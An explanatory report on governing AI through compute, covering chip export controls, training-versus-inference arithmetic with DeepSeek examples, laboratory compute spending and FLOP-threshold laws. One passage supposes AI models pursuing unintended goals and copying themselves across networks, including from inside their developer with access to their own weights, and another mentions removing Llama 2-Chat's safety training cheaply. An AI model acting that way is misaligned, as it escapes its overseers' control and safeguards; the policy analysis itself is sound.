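# Governing AI by controlling scarce inputs: training compute and extreme ultraviolet lithography

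## What is a chokepoint input, and why would anyone govern AI through one?

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace, so whoever controls it can decide who gets the product. In artificial intelligence (AI), the scarce input is compute, meaning the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them. Some researchers and governments conclude that anyone who wants to influence which AI systems get built should start with those companies, because the people who use the finished systems are too numerous to supervise.

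### What goes into an AI model

Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe data as the raw material and compute as the engine that processes it. Algorithms specify the operations the computer performs on the data, and skilled people put all of this to work. The paper compares how well a government could get hold of each input. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do with it. Compute, by contrast, depends on chips, which are physical objects. An inspector can count them, an owner can lock them up, and a chip running one customer's calculation is not available to another.

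Training turns these inputs into a model. The computer passes billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections wherever the network makes mistakes. The first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Engineers measure the total computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

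Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are the strengths of all those connections. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned. They are stored in a computer file, which costs about as much to copy as any other large file. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Some developers let anyone download the file, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers.

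Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. But a company with millions of customers runs many copies at once, and by 2024 this kind of inference already took up most of the world's AI compute.

In AI policy, an AI chip is a data-centre processor built for training and running AI models. The main type descends from video game graphics cards, which are good at doing many small calculations in parallel. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 paper, said in an interview *on the compute governance era and what has to come after* that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine, although people often associate chip controls with weapons. A rule on AI chips can therefore leave most ordinary electronics alone.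 BlueDot's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* makes a comparison with americium, which governments license and guard strictly because it could be used in a radioactive "dirty bomb". Common smoke detectors also contain a little americium, but regulators can ignore those amounts and watch the bulk quantities.

The tool governments have used most forcefully is the export control, which forbids companies to send certain goods or technical knowledge abroad, or to certain foreign buyers, without a licence. For example, an American hunter can buy a good night-vision scope in a shop but needs government permission to post many of the same scopes to a friend overseas. In October 2022 the United States applied this kind of rule to AI by prohibiting the sale of the most relevant chips to Chinese organisations.

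### The argument, step by step

The idea is older than those controls. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Hwang (2018) complained that most writing on AI treated hardware only as a source of ever more processing power. He argued that hardware is "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than software and data, and he named export controls and trade policy as existing levers. He spent only a few pages on this, at the end of a paper on other matters. Sastry and colleagues, who credit Hwang as among the first to make this point, built the full case in February 2024. They argue that four properties make compute governable: a large cluster of chips is hard to hide, its owner can shut others out, its power is easy to measure, and the supply chain for chips is narrow. A government could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, change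 who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules.

Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a leading AI developer. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues concede that readers may suspect a bias towards the interests of AI companies, and they call that suspicion healthy.

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows. A frontier model here is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time.

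1. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute.
2. Running one copy of the finished model takes little.
3. Once the weights exist, they spread easily.
4. So it is easier to control a model before anyone trains it than after its release.
5. The chips for training come from few suppliers.
6. So whoever controls those suppliers can limit who trains frontier models.

The fourth and sixth lines are inferences. The other four are empirical claims about how AI works and the current state of the chip industry, and any of them could be wrong or stop being true.

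The claim that training takes a great deal of compute is based on years of experience. Developers have kept getting better models by using more compute, and Sastry and colleagues report that the amount used to train notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010 on. But a given ability may not always require so much compute. Hwang already warned that control through compute "may not be permanent", since researchers were looking for methods that learn from fewer examples. BlueDot cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves every eight months. At that pace, a result that once took 10,000 chips would take about 160 of the same chips four years later.

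Heim and colleagues reply that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the best ones will still come from the few developers who can afford the most compute, and those few can still be governed. This is persuasive if the worry is about whoever is in the lead, but much less so if it is about a particular dangerous ability, because that ability costs less to develop every year no matter who leads. Some specialised models also need little compute from the start. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can and took about a hundredth of the training compute of a model like GPT-4.

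It is safer to claim that running one copy of a model takes little compute, but that claim doesn't cover running many copies. Newer "reasoning" systems also use more compute per answer because they run for longer while answering. If running a capable model took enough compute, heavy users would need large clusters too, and governments could find them the same way they find developers. That would weaken the case for concentrating on training and strengthen the case for controlling chips.

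How easily weights spread depends on whether developers publish them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off a customer or withdraw the model until someone steals them, and Sastry and colleagues consider theft by criminals and hostile states a real danger. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Others can also remove the model's safeguards. BlueDot mentions a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a family of models from Meta, for less than $200.

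*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) examines how published model weights affect countries that lack the hardware for training. These countries can partly get around the hardware barrier by downloading smaller versions of models trained elsewhere and running them on conventional servers. The paper describes this as a benefit for poorer countries but acknowledges that the same openness lets users remove the guardrails. It also limits what chip controls can achieve, because they restrict who can train a model, but a single well-supplied developer can make its model available to everyone else by publishing the weights.

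The claim that there are few suppliers is, for now, the best supported of the four. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to BlueDot, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this could change. The step from few suppliers to few developers also assumes that nobody gets access to the chips by another route, which the six lines leave out. A company can smuggle chips, draw on old stock, or rent them over the internet in a third country. In ChinaTalk's October 2026 interview *The Lithography Lever*, co-host Aqib Zakaria estimated that China can access almost as much compute by renting in South-East Asia as it has in Chinese-designed chips, but added that everyone's numbers are hazy.

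### Denying a rival, or binding every developer

Even if a government can limit who trains frontier models, it still has to decide whom to limit and for what purpose. In public debate, people often confuse two purposes.

One aim is to keep a rival state behind. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes containment as the core logic of American chip policy towards China. The newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, fits that description. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Its declared purpose is to stop "certain foreign actors" from using American technology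 against American security. It does not require American developers to test their models before releasing them.

Commercial interests have also shaped US controls on chip exports, alongside the aim of denying access. In December 2025 the Trump administration dropped its predecessor's presumption against selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Esposito and Sergi report that the new terms include a 25% charge on each shipment, paid to the US Treasury.

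The other purpose is to make every developer follow safety rules, wherever it is based. BlueDot's example is the European Union's AI Act, which places its strictest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They must report safety test results and any serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A 2023 American order, since repealed, set a similar reporting duty at 10^26 FLOP. Both rules use compute to identify which models need attention, and neither requires anyone to withhold chips. They would use compute as a chokepoint only if chipmakers or cloud companies had to refuse service to developers who broke the rules. The United States Studies Centre's *Compute capacity chokepoints offer a novel regulatory framework for AI* sketches something close to this, in which cloud companies would assess the risk of the calculations they host as well as the customer's identity. For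 instance, they would check whether a job looks like searching for a medicine or training a cyber weapon.

The two purposes call for different evidence. Denial works if the rival ends up with less compute than it would otherwise have had. The rival need not agree to anything, and the policy can succeed even if every developer at home is careless. A safety rule has to cover every major developer, because it fails if even one escapes it. The states that hold the chokepoint would have to apply the rule to their own companies, and rival states would have to accept it or be unable to get around it. Proof that export controls have held back Chinese chipmaking would therefore be little evidence that controlling the same inputs could make AI development safer.

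Some supporters of denial do connect the two aims. On ChinaTalk, the case for tighter controls on lithography machines is partly that a compute lead lasting into the 2030s would give the United States more time to deal with the consequences of increasingly powerful AI. That depends on the United States using the time that way, which an export control cannot ensure. The aims can also conflict, because a country that loses access to foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own supply. If it succeeds, a later safety rule that works through the foreign suppliers will not constrain it.

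## How much more computing does it take to train a model than to run it?

If the developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, two short formulas are enough to check the claim that training a frontier model takes a lot of compute and running one copy takes little.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. The weights of a model are also known as its parameters. Let N be the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens it goes through in training. Then, approximately:

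- training takes 6 × N × D FLOP
- running the model takes 2 × N FLOP for every token it reads or writes

### Where the 6 and the 2 come from

To process a token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total. Each weight therefore takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token that passes through N weights requires 2N FLOP. Engineers call this a forward pass, and a trained model produces an answer using only forward passes.

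Training begins with the same forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. The computer then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It makes two calculations for each weight. The first is how the error would change if the weight changed, which it uses to adjust the weight. The second is how the error would change if the incoming number changed, which it uses to continue into the previous layer. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes 4N operations per token, bringing the total to 6N. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same ratio, with a token taking about three times as much computing in training as in use.

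Dividing one formula by the other cancels N, so training a model takes as much computing as running it on 3 × D tokens, whatever the model's size.

### A worked example

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, gives the necessary numbers in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks called experts, and the model selects 8 of them for each token, along with one more that it always uses. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so N is 37 billion. D is 14.8 trillion tokens.

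- Training: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- One token: 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion FLOP
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP
- Training divided by one answer: about 44 billion

The chip-hours in the report allow a check on the training figure. DeepSeek's main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 54 days. If the formula is right, each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the H800's peak at about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek mostly used, and they assume that developers achieve 15–35% of the peak in this stage. The formula implies 23% for V3, which is within that range, so the training figure is consistent with the chip-hours.

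Later stages, mainly teaching the model to handle longer texts, brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and says this excludes its earlier research and experiments.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on two newer open-weight models, allows the same calculation.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
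| Parameters used per token (N) | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute per token of use | 74 billion FLOP | 26 billion FLOP | 98 billion FLOP |
| 1,000-token answers that equal training | 44 billion | 96 billion | 99 billion |

V4-Flash is smaller than V3, has a newer design, and was trained on more than twice as much data. It took less compute to train than V3 and uses about a third as much per answer. Even so, DeepSeek reports that before fine-tuning, V4-Flash beats V3.2, a later model the same size as V3, on most tests. Excluding the fine-tuning stages, the formula puts V4-Pro's training compute just below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act begin.

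Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention adds little compute for short texts but can account for most of it for very long ones. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much compute per token as V3.2, although it uses more parameters. That is possible only if attention made up roughly four fifths or more of V3.2's compute at that length. For long documents, then, the 2N rule can give an estimate several times too low.

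### Training against one running copy

The ratio of 44 billion is correct, but it compares training with a single answer, and developers train models to give many. For policy, it is more useful to compare the cluster that trained the model with a machine that can run a copy, because someone who gets hold of the weights needs such a machine to use them.

Memory limits how small a machine can run V3. At the speed the chips reached in training, a single H800 could do the arithmetic for about 4,600 tokens per second, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory. According to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), V3's weights occupy about 1,250 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The model uses only one parameter in eighteen for each token, but it may use any of its experts for the next one, so all the weights have to be in fast memory. This takes about 16 chips, or around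 half as many if the operator stores the weights at 8 bits. DeepSeek's training cluster was therefore more than a hundred times as large as the smallest machine that can run one copy.

Memory also limits how fast a copy can write. The chips have to fetch the active weights from memory for each new token, and with a single customer the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. With many customers at once, the chips can fetch a weight once and use it for everyone's next token. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) measured the effect on one server with four AMD accelerators. The server wrote about 89 tokens per second for a single client and 1,327 in total for 64 clients, fifteen times as many. It read long prompts faster still, at about 10,000 tokens per second, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one after another.

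That server would have to write at top speed around the clock for about 2,300 years to do as much arithmetic as training V4-Flash took. Running one copy therefore takes little compute, and one well-equipped server can be enough.

Companies that sell access to a model use bigger installations to save money. DeepSeek served V3 from units of 32 chips for processing prompts and units of 320 chips for generating answers. The estimate by Sastry and colleagues of a few dozen chips per copy falls between the technical minimum and the size of these commercial units.

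### How many copies can a training cluster run?

Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. People who speak of a million copies of a model usually mean a million simultaneous conversations or tasks, since one loaded set of weights serves many of them.

Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. If one chip can generate 2,000 tokens per second in total and each copy of the model needs 40, a chip can support 50 copies and the cluster can support an estimated 1.2 million.

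This assumes that the developer uses the whole cluster for inference, can keep every chip busy with well-filled batches of requests, and has enough memory. The chips have to store intermediate results for every token in a conversation, separately for each copy. With 80 gigabytes per chip, the cluster has 1.6 gigabytes for each of the 1.2 million copies, and the weights have to fit into the same memory. That is enough for short chats, but a copy that works through a large body of code or documents can need many times more, and the cluster can then run far fewer copies. Better designs also reduce how much has to be stored. At a million tokens, V4-Pro stores a tenth as much as V3.2.

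DeepSeek's figures for V3 give a more cautious estimate. If the 2,048 chips could write tokens as efficiently as they processed them in training, they would produce 9.5 million per second, enough for about 240,000 copies at 40 tokens per second each. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that memory access is the bottleneck when the model writes, and that each expert usually handles no more than 256 tokens at a time. Since each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts, a 320-chip unit can serve about 8,000 conversations at once, and the whole cluster about 50,000. At the AMD server's ratio of 64 clients to four accelerators, 2,048 accelerators would serve about 33,000.

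These rough figures for two models on different hardware both fall in the range of 16 to 26 copies per chip. At that rate, a million copies would take 40,000 to 60,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A million simultaneous copies is therefore plausible for a frontier developer whose model uses few parameters per token and handles short tasks, but too high for a very large model or for long tasks on the same chips.

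The number of AI agents each chip can run is also rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

This means that a developer with a training cluster can also run its model on a very large scale from the first day. Someone who steals the weights can run only as many copies as their own chips allow.

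### Training against all use

The result is very different when training is compared with total use. Like Sastry and colleagues, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) attributes most of the world's AI compute to inference, though it gives no figure. The split inside a frontier laboratory can be quite different, because worldwide totals include many companies that run AI models but never train a frontier one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

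Epoch AI argues that a laboratory should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. The argument began with an apparent coincidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens per day, or 36 trillion per year. Leading models at the time were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took as much compute as generating 30 trillion. A year of inference therefore took about as much compute as training a model.

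This is because a developer can use more of one kind of compute to save on the other. Suppose it uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. It could instead use 10 units to train a smaller model on much more data, and that model could be just as good while needing a tenth as much compute to run. The total would drop from 101 units to 20. A developer that uses far more compute on training than on inference can save by training less and letting the model compute longer for each answer. Total compute is lowest when neither change would save anything, and if a tenfold increase on one side allows exactly a tenfold reduction on the other, that happens at an even split.

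The result changes only moderately if training and inference compute trade off unevenly. If β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the split that minimizes total compute gives training a share of α/(α + β). If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, α is 2 and β is 1, so training gets two thirds of the total. One share would be ten times the other only if α and β differed tenfold, and there is no sign of that in the known techniques.

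Epoch AI acknowledges that the trade between training and inference could reach a limit. Once a developer has made its model as cheap to run as it can, further demand only adds to inference. The argument also assumes that developers can predict demand. Growth complicates the argument further, because a laboratory trains this year for the customers it expects next year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute fleet, measured by its power supply, has tripled every year since 2023. In a company growing that fast, a year's spending on new models will look large next to the cost of serving current customers, even if the two would even out over the life of each model.

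### How laboratories divide their compute

The best evidence comes from company accounts and leaks. These mostly give spending in dollars, which is only a rough guide to FLOP because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final training run does.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, or running its models. The figures come from documents shown to investors before the year was over, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Only about $500 million of the R&D spending went into the final training runs of models OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Inference therefore cost almost four times as much as the final training runs but just over a third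 as much as all R&D compute, so whether OpenAI spent more on training than on inference depends on how much of R&D counts as training.

Denain and Wu find a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that published accounts when they went public. Final training runs made up about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with just under 10% at OpenAI. These estimates have wide error bars, especially for MiniMax, where a single video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost.

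OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Leaked accounts, reported by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, show $19.2 billion for R&D and $7.5 billion for cost of revenue, the item that covers serving customers. These figures could still be consistent with an even compute split, because R&D expenses cover more than compute, and cost of revenue may not include all the compute that free users consume.

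Anthropic has moved the other way. It filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year at $8.9 billion. In the partly estimated breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. At least $5.9 billion, or two thirds, went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, so the low share for serving partly reflects how it rationed its chips.

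OpenAI's share for inference rose between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's fell between 2025 and 2026, so these figures do not support the common belief that inference overtakes training as AI companies grow. OpenAI expects training to remain the larger expense. It forecasts spending $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relays a report by The Information. OpenAI shared this plan with investors, and it has revised its forecasts sharply before.

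The observed splits are all well within the factor of ten that Epoch AI's argument allows. This is only weak confirmation, since a split is unlikely to fall outside so wide a range. The line between R&D and inference is also blurred. Anthropic's internal use of Claude is inference but counts towards R&D here, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, also consists largely of running the model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it is debatable whether to include models that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Including them would raise the total for inference.

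A training-compute threshold, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, applies to the compute that went into a particular model, but final training accounts for only a small share of a laboratory's compute, and most of its chips are doing something else at any given time. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. Limiting the supply of chips constrains far more of what a developer does, because it also affects experiments and inference. But Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money is spent on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leaders could match their results for a fraction of the cost. A country short of chips would then be less far behind than a comparison of total compute suggests.

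## Why might it be easier to govern the makers of AI models than their users?

Governments can regulate an AI model when a company develops it or when people use it. Sastry and colleagues expect any regulation of frontier models to include rules on use, but argue that these rules cannot prevent the most severe harms on their own, because regulators would not find every copy of a model and a single copy can do damage far from where it runs.

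### The limits of rules on use

A regulator has to know who is running a model to supervise how people use it. One well-equipped server can run a copy, and from the outside that server looks like any other. If the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, copies can be anywhere. Criminals and hostile states that steal weights have little reason to fear a fine.

A regulator could narrow the search to sensitive uses, such as a model with access to critical infrastructure, or to models with very many users. Sastry and colleagues object that some severe harms involve neither. Someone could use a model in private to design a new pathogen and then share the design widely. A model that understands software well could help write a virus that spreads across the internet. They also consider models that pursue goals nobody intended and copy themselves from network to network. That could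 start before the model has any customers, inside the company that built it, where it might have easier access to private code and its own weights.

The software example has become less hypothetical since 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a restricted group. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

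Fines and lawsuits usually come after the damage. This works for most products because the company can compensate the victims, but nobody could pay for a catastrophe. Governments already control the ingredients of some technologies for this reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers the weapons' precursors as well as the weapons themselves.

### Compute compared with data, algorithms and talent

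A regulator who wants to supervise development needs something to track. Sastry and colleagues compare the possible candidates on the four properties that they believe make compute governable:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable: others can find it | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable: its holder can keep others out | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
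| Quantifiable: others can measure it | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated: few suppliers provide it | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper bases these ratings on judgement rather than a formula, but its reasons are fairly concrete. A data centre for frontier training can be as big as several football fields and needs a large power supply, while a dataset or an algorithm fits on a disk. Only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023. However, a satellite image cannot show what a data centre is computing, and an owner could hide one underground or inside a factory.

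Algorithms are hard to keep from other people, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Talent is harder to measure than chips, whose speed and memory are known. Citation counts, one possible measure of talent, favour older researchers and vary between fields. The chip supply chain is also concentrated, with Nvidia having held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, and TSMC and ASML dominant further up the chain.

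Of the traits that make a technology easier to govern, a trained model rates highly only on concentration, because few companies can produce one. Finished copies are hard to find or measure, which is the argument for governing the makers rather than the users.

### How many frontier developers are there?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs to mid-2025. Only 12 developers made them, of which seven are American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Two used more than 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, by a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

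As of May 2026, CSIS counts three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, citing Epoch AI's data, and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The three come from two companies, xAI (Grok 3 and Grok 4) and OpenAI (GPT-4.5). But Epoch AI's older list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and omits Grok 4, while CSIS omits Claude Opus 4.

Such disagreements are hard to avoid because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also could not rule out that 22 further models were above 10^25. This weakens the claim that compute is easy to quantify. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but working out how much compute went into one model requires records that only the developer and its cloud provider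 have.

AI models have far more users than developers. In February 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, enough for 100 million answers of 1,000 words each. If every user had asked for ten such answers a day, OpenAI alone would have had ten million users. A regulator can meet regularly with a dozen developers but cannot check on millions of users.

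The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with 61 in its cautious scenario for 2030 and 528 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26. The three models that CSIS counted in May 2026 are far fewer than Epoch AI's projection implies, although secrecy may explain some of the gap.

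The number of models near the frontier can stay small even as more models pass a fixed compute threshold. In its middle scenario, Epoch AI expects only 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run. If that is right, a regulator who wants to watch only the leading developers will still have few companies to deal with.

### What rules on use can still do

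Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that regulation in other industries concentrates on harmful uses of products, for instance by banning the sale of substandard goods or making manufacturers liable for damage. Both examples bind the manufacturer, but they apply to a product that already exists. Regulating makers is therefore normal, but intervening before there is a product needs special justification.

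Much of the harm from AI also depends on how people use it. A program that scores loan applications can treat people unfairly even if it took little compute to train, and the same model may be harmless as a writing aid. The EU's AI Act therefore has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, which it classifies by their intended use, such as education, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it assesses by their capabilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful model to a jet engine that could go into many machines.

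The EU is enforcing its rules on AI models sooner than its rules on high-risk AI systems. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026, while the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

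Regulators can also reach many users through the few companies that host the models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Sastry and colleagues suggest that these hosts could check the identity of large customers and shut down a model that causes harm, much as web hosts take down illegal drug markets. They would leave the decisions to regulators, because hosts earn more by accepting customers.

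Developers can restrict use too, as long as they don't release the weights. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted partners. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to block access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for people who were not US citizens. The government could apply this rule about users through a single company.

None of this works on a copy that runs on someone's own server. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so plenty of hardware is also available outside the leading laboratories. The case for controlling development is therefore strongest for models whose weights the developer will publish or cannot protect. If a model stays on well-guarded servers, rules on use can do much more than the argument implies, except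 against dangers that arise inside the company.

### Dangerous models that need little compute

Supervising the largest developers does not stop somebody else from training a dangerous model with little compute. Biology is the usual example. AlphaFold 2 needed little compute to train, and Sastry and colleagues imagine a successor that could identify new pathogens with a small amount of inference. The 2023 US executive order tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

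Image generators are a less speculative case. A version of Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from text, can run on a phone, and people can use such tools to make fake photographs of real people. The EU has targeted the harmful use with a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024. One reason he gave was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

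Legislators have found it difficult to write a rule that covers small, powerful models. An earlier version of New York's law covered models trained on the outputs of a stronger model, a method called distillation, if the compute cost at least $5 million. This was probably a reaction to DeepSeek-R1, an unexpectedly cheap Chinese model. The final law leaves out the distillation provision, which CSIS points out would have missed small, powerful models made by any other method. A bill in Michigan would instead cover models with over $5 million in compute costs if the developer had also spent over $100 million on models in the past year. It would still miss a cheap model from a small team.

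Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls cannot reliably cover the hardware used for such models. They suggest using the more powerful models, which governments can supervise, to develop defences before the cheap ones become dangerous.

### Laws that begin at a number of FLOP

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Based on DeepSeek's figures for V3, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $16 million in rented chip time, and 10^26 FLOP about $160 million.

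| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | Model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | 10^26 FLOP | Notice to the government before training, and the results of safety tests |
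| California's S.B. 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours |

The American order also applied to hardware. Companies had to report computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, and cloud companies were to report foreign customers who rented enough compute for a very large training run.

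California and New York both have a second tier for "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which both states define as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In New York, they must also register with the state and regularly submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Rules on customers would miss these internal risks.

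In both states, the compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers must work out themselves whether they are above the threshold, and National Law Review advises them to write down their assumptions.

The EU began to use its powers on 29 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, about safety and security, went to companies that included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The basic duties evidently cover many more companies than the dozen at the frontier.

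None of these thresholds prohibits a training run. A proposed successor to New York's law would add audits by state-licensed firms and possibly limits on a developer's computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### A first filter or a poor proxy?

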